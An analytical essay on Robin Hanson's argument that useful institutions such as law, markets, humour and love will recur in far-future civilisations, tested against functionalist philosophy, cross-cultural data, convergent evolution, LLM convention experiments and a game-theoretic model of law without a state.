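# Will Law, Markets, Humour and Love Last into the Far Future?

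## The argument that useful institutions will last

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that many features of human society and the human mind, including law, markets, humour and love, exist because they are useful. He concludes that people should expect some version of these features in future civilisations, even those of very different minds. Other writers reply that the needs these features serve may vanish, that later beings may meet those needs in ways no human would recognise, or that a working substitute for human love or laughter would lack what people value in them. "Far future" here means a time distant enough for minds, bodies and means of reproduction to differ from those of people alive now.

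Hanson gave a compact form of the argument in a recorded talk with the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson, which he dates to 10 May 2023 in his press list, *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*. It is one of more than a dozen talks listed in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He had invited people with many views on the dangers of AI because, in his experience, the sides talk past each other. Aaronson announced the hour-long video in *Robin Hanson and I discuss the AI future*. The game designer Frank Lantz condensed this talk and two others in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, and warned readers not to take his sentences as direct quotes.

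In Lantz's version, Aaronson says that some parts of morality, such as the golden rule, seem as hard to vary as arithmetic. Hanson agrees and extends the point to many features of societies and minds, including laughter, anger, love, law, markets and language. He says these exist for functional reasons, which are also reasons to expect some version of them later. When people tell him they fear that laughter will disappear, he thinks of its function. He allows that future laughter and love may differ somewhat from ours, and reports that critics then insist future beings must love and laugh the way humans do.

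Aaronson responded that science fiction writers give their far-future beings familiar drives and conflicts because readers could not follow the story otherwise. He meant this as an observation about stories, but it also implies that being able to picture a galactic empire with courts, merchants and jealous lovers is not evidence that such things will last. They are easy to picture because plots need them. A case for persistence has to rest on what courts, markets and love do.

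### The terms

A function, in this debate, is an effect of a feature that helps explain why the feature exists or persists. Queuing at a bakery settles who is next without a quarrel, and that is a large part of why customers keep doing it, even if they have never thought about it. Hanson stressed this lack of awareness in a conversation with the AI researcher Katja Grace. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told her that people know what they do but not very well why they do it, and that they cannot say whether they want profits in order to be liked or want to be liked in order to make profits. Asking people why they laugh or marry is therefore a poor way to find out what functions laughter and marriage serve.

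A functional equivalent, an idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, is a different arrangement that meets the same need. For example, a bakery could replace its queue with numbered tickets. A by-product, or spandrel, is a feature that came along with something useful but wasn't kept for any use of its own, like the chat between strangers in the queue. If the bakery switched to tickets, the chat might stop, but the shop would sell as much bread as before. Hanson accepts that some human values are spandrels, and asked Grace whether those were the ones she worried about losing.

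A trait is adaptive if it tends to make the lineage or culture that carries it more common over time. For example, a village's custom of boiling its drinking water is adaptive because more of the children survive to pass it on. Hanson told Grace that his most confident prediction is that our descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances. This prediction is less specific than it may sound, because it doesn't mention any particular institution or emotion.

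The last term is Hanson's favourite case. An em is a hypothetical computer emulation of a particular human brain, which its owner could copy. An accountancy firm might run fifty copies of one good accountant in the tax season and a single copy for the rest of the year. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* is about a society of ems, and his Quillette essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023) describes them as far more "human" than other kinds of AI. They are a useful middle case because an em starts with a human mind but has a body and a way of reproducing that are nothing like ours.

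### The four premises

Hanson does not number his steps, but his remarks to Aaronson need four premises if they are to reassure anyone.

1. Origin: the feature exists for its function.
2. Need: the need that it meets will remain.
3. Recurrence: later beings will meet that need in a recognisably similar way.
4. Value: the changed version keeps enough of what matters in the present one.

The origin premise is a claim about the past and present, so biologists, historians and anthropologists can look for evidence for or against it now. The need and recurrence premises are predictions. The value premise is a judgement of worth, which no observation of the future would settle.

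Suppose, for illustration, that people laugh to show each other that a shove is meant in play. The origin premise would be false if laughter were instead a by-product of something else, such as the way humans breathe when excited. The need for such a signal might disappear among beings who could read each other's intentions directly. If the need remained, they might meet it with a silent one-digit signal that no human would call a laugh, and recurrence would fail. Even if they laughed aloud at the right moments, a visitor from our time might find nothing in their laughter to care about.

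The forecast needs all of the first three premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, would give the forecast about 51%. These figures are invented, and they will differ a good deal between law and humour, which is a reason to test each feature separately.

The third premise also trades off against the fourth, depending on how broadly "some version" is read. If any signal of playful intent counts as a version of laughter, recurrence is quite likely, but it is much less clear that the future version has what people prize in laughing. Counting only something close to human laughter makes the value premise easy to grant but recurrence very unlikely. Hanson is aware of the difficulty, and described to Grace a ladder of abstraction from one song up to music in general, with no principle for where to stop.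 A defender of the argument has to use the same reading of "some version" in both premises.

### Recurrence and inheritance

In his discussion with Aaronson, Hanson argued that these things would last because they are useful. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he used a similar list for a different purpose, writing that our "weird AI descendants" will inherit from us "humor, love, arguments, stories, democracy, markets, law, and much more". A reader quoted the sentence in the comments and asked how he knew they would inherit any of those things.

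The answer depends on whether Hanson has recurrence or inheritance in mind. A feature recurs when the same need makes it arise again, without anyone copying it. It is inherited when successors copy it from their predecessors, whether or not it is still useful. Road traffic involves both. Any society with fast vehicles will want a rule about which side to drive on, and would presumably invent one if it had none. But the British keep left because they inherited that rule, and a country with no British past might as easily keep right. Similarly, descendants might rediscover markets because they have things to exchange, or they might trade because the people who built them traded.

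Hanson's case for inheritance starts with how firms make AIs. He argues in Quillette that designers will shape AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into roughly human-shaped social roles. In conversation with Grace, he compared this to raising children, whom adults pressure to act as if they shared adult values until they do. His example was ChatGPT, which he said cares about *Star Trek* versus *Star Wars* because people made it care. Grace replied that it could briefly pretend to care. Hanson predicted that its descendants would really care.

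Hanson does not think the copying will stay faithful. In his Overcoming Bias summary, he expects the values and styles of AIs to drift along with those of humans while AIs are a minority of the economy, and to keep drifting with less human influence once AIs dominate it. He still expects a family resemblance to last, with our AI descendants differing from the AIs of an alien species about as much as we differ from that species' biological ancestors. Ems would inherit the most from humans, since each would start as a copy of a particular person. Yet in Lantz's version of the Aaronson talk, Hanson says that even a world containing only ems would grow strange, with no obvious limit.

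Recurrence is the more likely route where a need has few good solutions, while inheritance matters more where it has many. Hanson made this point to Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, in a talk on 9 May 2023. In Lantz's paraphrase, he said that if the pressures on a society were simple and strong enough to allow only one answer, evolution would reach it from any starting point, so ancestry would make no difference. Legacies survive where several answers would work, as with the sites of cities, human languages and programming languages.

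This causes some trouble for the list he gave to Aaronson. Later in the Mowshowitz talk, Hanson used the diversity of living things to argue that a richer economy leaves room for variety. Someone reasoning from fundamentals might have expected a single best organism for turning sunlight and nutrients into life, but many kinds evolved. The example supports his argument, but it also shows that one basic need can have a huge number of solutions, many of which bear little resemblance to each other. If exchange or courtship is like that, function alone will not bring back anything that a human would recognise, and the recognisable part will have to be passed down by copying.

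Copying may fail to preserve a feature over long periods because, as Hanson told Mowshowitz, places that do not allow change get outcompeted. A burdensome custom that no longer has a use is vulnerable to this competition, unless it has become a standard that no one can abandon alone without losing out, such as which side of the road to drive on. So inheritance can preserve a feature after the need for it has gone, though no one knows for how long, and the feature is much more likely to last if it is still useful. Both routes therefore depend mostly on the need premise.

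### Why Hanson expects large change in any case

The question is more pressing because Hanson thinks our descendants will be very different from us, with or without AI. In a short post on Overcoming Bias, he derived this from three assumptions. The first is that humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail. The second is that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technical and economic change. The third is that past trends and the best available theories, as he reads them, suggest these rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, even if they are all human.

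The third assumption is the boldest. Hanson told Mowshowitz, in Lantz's paraphrase, that the economy now doubles roughly every 15 years, that a few hundred years ago it took 1,000 years to double, and that 20,000 years ago it took 250,000. Those figures imply two past accelerations, of about 250-fold and 67-fold. A further fiftyfold acceleration would bring the doubling time below four months. Two cases are not much evidence for a third, let alone for one in the coming century. But little in the argument about law and love depends on the date, because with slower growth the same differences would still build up, only over a longer time.

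Critics in the series mostly challenged the first two assumptions. Grace suggested that instrumental values change a lot while a core, such as the value of experiencing happiness, stays the same. Hanson replied that the ancients did not care much about happiness compared with us. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek, after getting over the shock, would see a lot of good in the modern world and on reflection endorse most of its attitudes, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson countered that the same Greek might mourn the loss of the worship of his gods, respect for family lineages and elders, and the placing of family devotion ahead of romance. Aaronson observed that people still read the Socratic dialogues after 2,500 years because the questions still seem relevant, and guessed that Plato would find the present ordinary after living in it for a decade.

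The historical record is not enough to decide between them, because people in every recorded culture had much the same kind of brain. Their values varied widely, but there may still be a limit to how far human values can vary. Hanson doubts that any unmodifiable "human core" will hold change back much, and he notes in his Overcoming Bias summary that genetic engineering and mind-reading would give people new ways to alter values and mental styles. This seems the stronger consideration for the far future, as defined above, because a limit that comes from human biology offers little assurance about beings whose biology has changed, or who have none.

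Hanson thinks values are plastic but still expects love and law to last, and both views fit his account of why values change. Foragers had one set of values, he told Grace, and farming brought pressures that favoured another. As people have grown richer over the past few centuries, those pressures have eased and people have partly gone back to forager values. They are still like farmers at work, with its hierarchy and obedience, but like foragers at home, with their travel and art. On this account values follow circumstances, so they should hold while circumstances stay the same and return if earlier circumstances return. Hanson uses the same theory to forecast both upheaval and the survival of laughter, by guessing which circumstances will change and which will not.

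Mowshowitz said that the Greeks worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, and that someone who learned those reasons had lapsed would be fine with giving up the worship. Hanson objected that most people don't think of their attitudes to marriage, children, nation and war as functional. They can both be right. An attitude may have spread because it was useful, yet someone who holds it may feel it is worth keeping for its own sake, and so will not be consoled to learn that it is no longer useful.

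### Agreement on the forecast

The critics in these talks often granted Hanson's predictions. When asked, Mowshowitz agreed that most people would at first be repelled by the world of a billion years from now, and added that they would prefer its abundance with values closer to their own. According to Lantz, Mowshowitz found it funny that Hanson already believed the things Mowshowitz usually has to persuade people of, and that most people would be against AI if they believed them too. Hanson replied that most people would be against all change if they understood how strange the future is likely to get. He wanted to bet against them, which he said was not quite the same as feeling confident that they were wrong.

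He makes the bet because our ancestors might also have voted no had they seen what was coming, and then we would not be here. This is a weak defence of the value premise. People who emerge from a long series of changes will tend to approve of them, because the changes shaped their standards, and this would be true even of changes we would call a disaster. The argument does support a more modest point, which is probably sound, that our initial recoil from an outcome is poor evidence that it is bad.

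Grace's objection would stand even if every prediction came true. She asked Hanson to compare someone who enjoys an experience with a process that behaves the same way but has no experience and only tries to make a number go up. She thought the difference mattered a great deal. Hanson suggested that builders could cheaply add an "experience" module to every AI, but Grace was not sure that anyone could. He also said that nobody will ever see physical proof of consciousness. If he is right, they could agree on everything they saw such beings do, including trading, joking and pairing off, and still be unable to settle whether any of it was worth having.

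Hanson attributes much of the resistance to partiality, a preference for "us" over "them", and he would rather ask whether descendants respect law than whether they share our values. He does have a minimum standard for the future, although he told Mowshowitz that he finds such judgements very hard to make. A vastly uniform universe would disappoint him, but one in which AIs had made something complex, with many interacting parts, would look interesting. Mowshowitz had already asked for more, wanting AIs whose priorities and values people had carefully shaped, and he thought it good to be partial in this way.

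## Does the same need bring the same institution back?

Social scientists were debating the origin and recurrence premises long before Hanson relied on them. The debate grew out of functionalism, a school of anthropology that explained customs by what they contribute to a society. Bronisław Malinowski, one of its founders, held that in every type of civilisation, every custom, object, idea and belief has some vital function. He thought, for example, that fishermen turn to magic before entering dangerous waters because it gives them confidence. If such explanations are right, similar needs should produce similar customs, which would partly support Hanson's forecast.

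### What a need can explain

The philosopher Carl Hempel examined such explanations in *The Logic of Functional Analysis* (1959). Functional analysis, as McLaughlin (2009), in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science*, summarises Hempel's view, studies a part of a complex biological or social system in relation to the role it plays there. Hempel set out the reasoning step by step. Applied to the fishermen, it runs like this:

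1. The society is working adequately.
2. It can work adequately only if something keeps its fishermen confident.
3. Magic would keep them confident.
4. So the society has magic.

The conclusion does not follow, because prayer, better boats or strong drink might also keep the fishermen confident. Merton called such alternatives functional equivalents. The first three lines show only that the society has at least one of the things that would keep them confident. To conclude that it has magic, the functionalist has to add that nothing else would work, and Hempel thought claims of this sort very hard to defend.

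Forecasts have the same gap. Suppose that any future society will need to settle disputes. From Hempel's argument we can then predict only that it will have some way of settling them, which could be courts, but also feuds with fixed compensation, a feared arbitrator, or moving away from the neighbours. Future minds will probably have more options than we do, since they may be able to do things we can't, such as inspect each other's memories. The first line of the argument also limits the forecast to societies that thrive, because some societies have needs that nothing meets, and they fall apart. Hanson would presumably accept this restriction, since he expects our descendants to be adaptive.

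The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* describes how the philosopher Ernest Nagel argued from a need to the particular thing that meets it by holding the system's organisation fixed. Many devices could pump blood, but in a body organised like a normal human one only the heart does, so the heart is necessary for bodies of that kind. This works well for physiology but is much less useful for the far future, where the organisation of minds and bodies may itself change.

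"Function" also has a weaker sense. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) proposed that naming an item's function explains how a larger system does what it does. He observed that almost all philosophers since Hempel and Nagel had assumed the point was to explain why the item is there. A sociologist who reports that courts help strangers to trade may be right about how a modern economy works without explaining why courts exist. Hanson's origin premise needs the stronger claim that an institution's function explains why it exists.

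### The missing feedback

In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), the political theorist Jon Elster set a demanding test for the stronger claim. He argued that a benefit explains a practice only if it feeds back, through the group that enjoys it, to keep the practice going. The people involved must also neither intend the benefit nor recognise that the practice produces it, because otherwise their intentions would explain the practice. Elster complained that Marxist writers usually pointed to a benefit without showing that these conditions were met.

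*Analytical Marxism* (Roemer, 1986) includes a restatement by Elster alongside a defence of functional explanation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. One of Elster's examples shows that a practice can bring a benefit wherever it occurs without the benefit explaining the practice. The subjects of ancient rulers mostly accepted their lot. Their resignation was useful to the rulers, and it occurred in just those societies where it would be useful, the very unequal ones. But Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, thought that the subjects had resigned themselves spontaneously. On this account, severe inequality both produced the resignation and made it useful. Someone who noticed only that resignation occurred where it was useful could easily conclude that people submitted because it served their rulers.

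Cohen agreed that an institution's benefit is not enough to explain why people adopt it. In his example, ten communities are close to collapse because they have no religion. A prophet visits all of them, but only one accepts his teaching, and it alone survives. Its members did need a religion, but they adopted this one because they liked the prophet's looks.

Cohen denied, however, that one must know the mechanism before accepting a functional explanation. Someone who has never heard of oxygen can still be sure that a match lit because somebody struck it. A naturalist who knew no genetics, but saw insects repeatedly develop resistance to new pesticides, could rightly conclude that they do so because resistance protects them. If factories in an industry grow whenever growth would cut costs, and not otherwise, it is reasonable to think that they grow because growth would cut costs. Cohen explained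 the growth by a fact that was already true before it happened, namely that larger factories in that industry would be cheaper to run. The savings themselves come after the growth, so they can't cause it.

By 1986 Elster found this hard to fault in principle, but he still had practical objections. Cohen's method needs many cases to support a generalisation, and for the largest changes, such as the rise of capitalism, there may be only one. Elster also thought the comparison with biology fails because a society's circumstances usually change faster than its institutions can adapt.

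Cohen probably has the stronger argument about explaining the past, and may be able to do without the mechanism there. But the mechanism matters to Hanson's forecast, because the feedback has to operate in the future as well. If courts exist because kings found them useful for raising revenue, their usefulness to traders is no reason to expect them where there are no kings.

### Design, selection and imitation

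Design is the simplest mechanism. People see that an arrangement would help them and set it up, as when managers enlarge a factory to save money. Elster's definition excludes such cases because the benefit is intended, but a forecaster has no reason to exclude them. Future beings who understand their needs better than we do would presumably design more of their institutions. They would also be better at finding alternatives, so design makes it more likely that a need will be met but somewhat less likely that the old institution will meet it.

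Selection requires no insight. In Cohen's version, some firms expand for silly reasons, such as prestige, and the larger ones then drive the others out of business. Whole societies can compete the same way, but slowly. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated the speed in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), using records of how often local groups in New Guinea broke up or died out. They concluded that a single custom that benefits groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. That is too slow to explain many customs that anthropologists have attributed to group benefit, and it supports Elster's worry about changing circumstances. Selection between groups could still explain features that have been useful for several thousand years.

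Imitation is much faster. Cohen's list does not include it, although he has a third mechanism, in which ideas and practices adapt to new uses, much as Lamarck thought organs do. Hanson does include it. In Lantz's paraphrase, he told Grace that successful cultures spread by persisting, by growing, and because other cultures copy them. But imitators often can't tell which part of a successful society made it succeed. They may copy its useful courts and also the wigs its judges wear, which are useless. Imitation can therefore spread by-products almost as readily as useful features, and a practice found everywhere may be widespread because societies copied it along with useful ones.

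All three mechanisms surely operate, so the general objection to functional explanation fails. But anyone who explains law or laughter this way still has to show which mechanism operated and whether it would operate again.

### What human societies have in common

If useful institutions recur, we would expect to find them in many societies that had little to do with each other. The sociologist Talcott Parsons made a similar claim in *Evolutionary Universals in Society* (1964). He defined an evolutionary universal as a development so important to further evolution that various systems, operating under different conditions, are likely to "hit upon" it. He listed six for societies that had left what he called the primitive stage: social stratification, explicit cultural legitimation of political authority, bureaucracy, money and markets, a legal system with general rules, and democratic association.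 He thought even the simplest human societies already had religion, language, kinship and technology.

Parsons claimed only that societies without markets and law could not reach the higher levels of adaptive capacity, meaning the ability to cope with a wide and uncertain environment. They could still survive in a niche, as bacteria survive alongside mammals. Unless that ability can be measured without looking at a society's institutions, the claim risks being true by definition. The Inca empire is an obvious test, because it governed millions of people with little sign of markets.

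Parsons's model was the eye. Vision, he wrote, had evolved independently in molluscs, insects and vertebrates, with quite different anatomy in each, though all three use the same chemistry involving vitamin A. He saw no evidence against each group having acquired that chemistry independently. Biologists have since found that the light-sensitive proteins in all three groups descend from a common ancestor, and that the groups share genes that control how eyes develop. In 1995 Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring made fruit flies grow extra eyes on their legs and wings by switching on one such gene, and the mouse version of the gene also worked. The shared chemistry, which had looked like a striking coincidence, was inherited. A similarity between two legal systems could also turn out to be inherited.

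In *Human Universals* (1991), the anthropologist Donald Brown instead collected features with no known exception among human peoples. His list includes trade, jokes, marriage, and law in the sense of rights and obligations. These categories are broad. The list includes trade but not markets with prices, and "law" covers peoples who have no judges or written rules. The categories narrow enough for a visitor to recognise at once tend to concern the body and the emotions, such as facial expressions of fear.

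Brown also gave several explanations for universals in *Human Universals, Human Nature & Human Culture* (2004). Some universals, such as the use of fire, are probably very old and useful inventions that people carried as they spread over the earth. Others reflect physical facts, as kinship terms reflect the facts of birth. Many come from the way the human mind works. Only the explanation from physical facts would apply to other kinds of mind without further argument, and even those facts could differ, since beings who reproduce by copying would have no births for kinship terms to describe.

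The largest statistical study of the question uses Seshat, a databank in which historians and archaeologists record features of past societies. Peter Turchin and colleagues published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2018. They took 414 societies from 30 regions, spanning about 10,000 years, and combined 51 variables into nine characteristics:

- population
- territory
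- the size of the largest city
- levels of hierarchy
- government, including legal codes, judges and courts
- infrastructure, including marketplaces
- writing and record-keeping
- kinds of text
- money

They then used principal component analysis to find the combination of the nine characteristics along which the cases differed most. That single combination accounted for about 77% of the variation. If the characteristics had been unrelated, each combination would have accounted for about 11%.

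This is good evidence that states, courts, writing and money tend to appear together as societies grow, but weaker evidence that any of them is necessary. Four of the nine characteristics measure size or layers of command, and we would expect a populous empire to have a large city or several ranks of official. The figure also describes all nine characteristics together, so a society could lack marketplaces and still fall close to where its other characteristics would place it.

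Jaeweon Shin and colleagues reanalysed the Seshat data in *Scale and Information-Processing Thresholds in Holocene Social Evolution* (2020). They argued that the single dimension hides a sequence, in which societies first grow in size, then improve their writing, money and record-keeping, and then grow again. That pattern fits the idea that large societies reach a point where they must handle information better before they can grow further. It supports Hanson more than a correlation alone would.

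Bret Beheim and colleagues showed in 2021 that a different Seshat study, on belief in moralising gods, had mostly counted missing evidence as evidence of absence, and that its main result depended on this choice. Its authors retracted the paper. The 2018 study instead filled in missing values with repeated statistical estimates, so it does not share this error. But any claim that an institution first appeared at a particular level of complexity still calls for caution, because small societies without writing leave fewer traces of everything.

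In a 2022 study in *Science Advances*, Turchin and colleagues examined what drives the growth of complexity. The best predictors were agriculture and military technology, especially cavalry and iron weapons. Measures of a society's internal need for coordination did worse. If this is right, many institutions spread because the societies that had them won wars, and a peaceful or unified future would lack that feedback mechanism.

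### How many cases are there?

Independent cases of an institution are hard to count because societies copy one another. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples, and Francis Galton, who was chairing the meeting, asked how many of them were independent. If fifty neighbouring peoples took a custom from one source, they are closer to one observation than to fifty. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. Parsons was aware of it, and distinguished the conditions under which an institution first arises from those under which other societies adopt it.

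Researchers can partly correct for this problem by choosing societies that are far apart, or by including geographical distance and shared ancestry in the statistics, as Turchin and colleagues did in 2022. The Americas are especially helpful because their large societies developed for thousands of years with little or no contact with Eurasia, yet also had cities, rulers, tribute and long-distance trade. Some recurrence among humans is therefore hard to deny.

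The other difficulty is that every society we could sample consists of human beings. A Maya farmer and a Sumerian one never copied each other, but they had the same kind of brain, with much the same capacity for resentment, gossip and shame. If human societies have law because people resent unfair treatment, law will turn up wherever there are people, but not necessarily among beings who feel no resentment. Cross-cultural surveys that find romantic love in most societies have the same limitation.

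Suppose that 300 human societies all have some body that settles disputes. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance that the next case will resemble them. After *s* successes in *n* independent trials, and with no other information, the estimate is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

| What counts as a case | Cases | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Each society | 300 | 301/302, about 99.7% |
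| Each independent invention (say ten) | 10 | 11/12, about 92% |
| Each kind of mind | 1 | 2/3, about 67% |

The middle row applies to a new human society that starts from scratch. For a society of some other kind of mind, only the last row applies, and finding another 3,000 human societies with courts would not change its estimate. The rule gives 50% when there are no cases, so all of human history raises the estimate by 17 points. These figures are only illustrative, since the starting point is arbitrary. Even the one case may be a biased sample. Scholars who ask about the future of law probably live in a society elaborate enough to support them, and such a society has presumably found some way to settle disputes. They would therefore find one success in their own society even if success were rare elsewhere.

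Hanson argues from competition, without relying on counting or referring to human psychology. He told the podcast host David Wright, in *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, that competition has been a fairly robust feature of life so far, and that other robust features build on it. Competing creatures do better with senses, memory and some way of choosing what to do. Once they can also anticipate each other's plans, they face situations where everyone loses by failing to coordinate, so they have a use for language, organisations, governance and law.

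This is the right kind of argument for the purpose, and it makes some form of coordination among future agents quite likely. But it applies only to Hempel's set as a whole, so it gives no reason to expect a judge, a contract or a price in particular. Hanson more or less concedes this. He told Wright that people have spent the last 100,000 years finding ways to manage minds like ours, and that those minds have not fundamentally changed. He advised asking how general each feature's functions are, and he expected many to be general and many not.

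### What evolution repeats

Biology has a great advantage over history here because it can compare lineages that have been separate for hundreds of millions of years. Biologists have used them to argue about whether evolution would turn out the same way twice. Stephen Jay Gould, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), thought that it would not. He held that luck had largely determined which animals of the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed about 500 million years old, left descendants. If the tape of life were replayed from that point, he argued, nothing like a human being would be likely to appear.

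Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had described many of those fossils, drew the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003) he collected hundreds of cases of convergence, where unrelated lineages evolved similar features. The octopus has an eye with a lens and retina, much like ours, although our last common ancestor had no such eye. Conway Morris concluded that there are only so many good ways to be a living thing, and that something like human intelligence was more or less bound to evolve.

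Later work has partly supported each of them. Jonathan Losos, who studies the anole lizards of the Caribbean, found one of the best examples of repetition. On each of four large islands, anoles separately evolved into similar specialists, some with long legs for living on broad tree trunks and others with short legs for living on twigs. But in *Improbable Destinies* (2017) he also stressed how often evolution doesn't repeat itself. Kangaroos graze in Australia much as deer and antelope do elsewhere, but they look nothing like deer. Losos observed that convergence is most common among close relatives, which start with similar bodies and genes, as the anoles did on each island.

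Richard Lenski's experiment with bacteria allows a more direct test. In 1988 he started twelve populations of *E. coli* from the same strain and gave them the same food. All twelve evolved to grow faster on it. After more than 30,000 generations, one population also evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks all along. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from later generations, which already carried some change that made it possible. The faster growth was easy to forecast, but the use of citrate depended on that population's history.

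In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), the philosopher Russell Powell argued that many of Conway Morris's examples don't count against Gould, because the lineages involved reused the same inherited genes and ways of building a body. But he thought that some convergences do count. He gave most weight to active animals that form an image of their surroundings and act on it, which evolved separately among vertebrates, arthropods and molluscs. He was much less confident about human-like intelligence with accumulated culture, which has appeared only once.

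The biological evidence supports a broad reading of the recurrence premise better than a narrow one. Sight, flight and grazing have recurred in distant lineages, but usually in forms that are easy to tell apart. Close copies occur mainly where the starting points were similar. This is a problem for a forecast about "very different minds", because biology gives the least reason to expect close copies when the starting points differ so much.

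### When several outcomes are stable

Even identical creatures with identical needs may end up with different institutions. Suppose the farmers of a district want to hold a weekly market. Each gains by going on the day the others go, and nobody cares which day it is. Any of the seven days is then a stable outcome, because once everyone goes on Thursday, no farmer gains by turning up alone on Monday. Their need makes a market day very likely, but the day they settle on is a matter of chance. Two districts that never had contact would choose the same day only one time in seven.

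Hanson thinks much of social life is like this, and that our legacy to the future lies in such choices. He took the point further with Aaronson. In Lantz's paraphrase, he suggested separating the ways minds and cultures can vary into those where societies end up in the same place from many different starting points and those where they just drift. He noted that many people think Plato would come round to modern opinions only because he was human, and that minds from a larger space would not. Hanson replied that AIs will start out on the path with us, which may be enough for some of the same convergence.

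The reply has some force, but it changes the argument. If AIs arrive at human-like institutions because they began near us, then what they share with us depends on inheritance and not only on how useful the institutions are. In the market example, newcomers would go to market on Thursday because the farmers already did.

### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli watched groups of language models settle on conventions. They paired models at random from groups of 24 or more and asked each to pick a name from a short list. Both gained points if their picks matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model could remember only its own recent rounds, and the prompt did not mention a wider group. Even so, whole groups came to use one name. Some names won more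 often than others, even where single models showed no preference between them, and a committed minority could sometimes switch the group to a new name.

An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), gave its agents a harder problem. Each could donate points to a partner, who received double the amount, and the agents that earned the most passed their strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more cooperative than groups of GPT-4o agents. Chance also mattered, since repeated runs with the same model turned out differently, as one would expect where several outcomes are stable.

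These groups do not clearly count as a second kind of mind, because the models learned from human writing, so the last row of the table stays at one case out of one. Human writing is full of people agreeing on names, returning favours and punishing cheats, and it includes textbooks on the very games the researchers used. When the models settle on a shared name, they may be responding to the rewards or continuing a pattern they absorbed from us. Both explanations predict the same behaviour here, so running more groups of the same models would not show which is right.

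Agents that have never seen human text allow a cleaner test. In *Anti-Efficient Encoding in Emergent Communication* (2019), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks from scratch to send each other messages. The networks developed a working code, but they used their longest messages for the most common items, whereas the most common words in human languages tend to be short. Long messages were easier for the receiving network to tell apart, and the sender had no penalty for using them. When the researchers added a penalty for length, the messages for common items became shorter. People already face a similar penalty because speaking takes time and effort.

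## Law: peace among agents who disagree

Hanson's argument from competition gives some reason to expect coordination among future agents, but does not show what form it would take. "Law" here means the combination of public rules, an accepted way to settle whether someone has broken them, and penalties that enough others will help to impose. Modern countries get these from parliaments, courts and police. If law always needed a state, it would be less likely to last into the far future, because states have existed for only about five thousand years and may not suit other kinds of mind.

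### Law without a state

In *What is Law?* (2012), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast showed how law could work where nobody can enforce it alone. They call an order legal if an identifiable institution deliberately classes some acts as wrongful and people largely avoid those acts as a result. This excludes customs that develop without anyone designing them, such as queuing in a bakery.

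Their model has one seller and two regular buyers. Suppose, with invented figures, that two bakers each buy a sack of flour a week from the same miller for £10. Good flour costs him £6 to supply, so he makes £4 a sack. Occasionally he can send one of them worthless flour that costs him nothing, saving £6. If only the cheated baker stays away the following week, the miller loses £4 and is still £2 better off. If both stay away, he loses £8, so the threat of a joint boycott would deter him from cheating.

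The other baker has no obvious reason to join the boycott. Suppose a good sack is worth £20 to her, and without any threat the miller would cheat her one week in four. Buying from him still gains her £5 a week on average, so a week's boycott costs her £5 and does nothing about the bad sack her colleague has already paid for. The bakers also disagree about what counts as a breach. One who keeps no stock may object to a late delivery that the other would hardly notice. If these standards are private, the miller doesn't know what to avoid and neither baker knows when to boycott on the other's behalf.

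Hadfield and Weingast solve both problems by adding an institution that can't use force, such as a village elder who only announces whether a delivery was wrongful. Whenever the elder rules against the miller, both bakers boycott him for a week, whichever of them he wronged. If one baker keeps buying, the other baker and the miller conclude that the elder's rules no longer suit her and that she won't boycott next time either. The miller then no longer has to fear a boycott from either baker. To prevent this, each baker joins the boycott even though it costs her £5 that week.

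Her sacrifice is worth making only if the elder's rules agree with her own judgement often enough. Let *r* be the share of the deliveries she considers wrongful that the elder would also condemn, θ the chance each week that an undeterred miller cheats her, *V* the value of a good sack, *P* the price, and δ the weight she puts on a pound next week compared with a pound today. If she is sure the boycott will work, she gains by joining when

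*r* > ((1 − δ)/δ) × ((1 − θ)*V* − *P*)/(θ*V*)

With the figures above, the second fraction equals 1. If δ is 0.9, she will accept an elder who condemns just over one in nine of the deliveries she objects to. If δ is 0.8, the elder has to condemn more than one in four, and doubts about the other baker raise that minimum further. Below 0.75, the miller cares so little about next week that even a joint boycott doesn't deter him. Patient agents can therefore live under law that suits them rather badly, while very impatient ones can't sustain this kind of law at all.

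These requirements explain why the rules would resemble existing law. The bakers have to predict how the elder will treat cases that haven't come up yet, so the rules must be general and stable. The elder has to hear each side in public, because outsiders don't know a baker's circumstances. The rules also need one final arbiter, because otherwise nobody could distinguish a baker who read the rules differently from one who had abandoned them.

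This is a more specific prediction than "some way of settling disputes", and it doesn't depend on human psychology, since the bakers feel no resentment and have no sense of fairness. In a later paper, Hadfield and Weingast complained that other scholars start with either a state that punishes people or people who already like fairness, and so take for granted what they should explain.

The 2012 model proves that such an order is possible but leaves out how one would begin. An earlier draft, Hadfield and Weingast's *What is Law?* (2011), included a simple way for one to start. One buyer boycotts alone and announces whose rules it is following, the second buyer joins in the next period, and from then on the seller behaves. The first buyer bears the cost of boycotting for longer, so it needs rules that suit it better, but if they suited only the first buyer, the second would never join.

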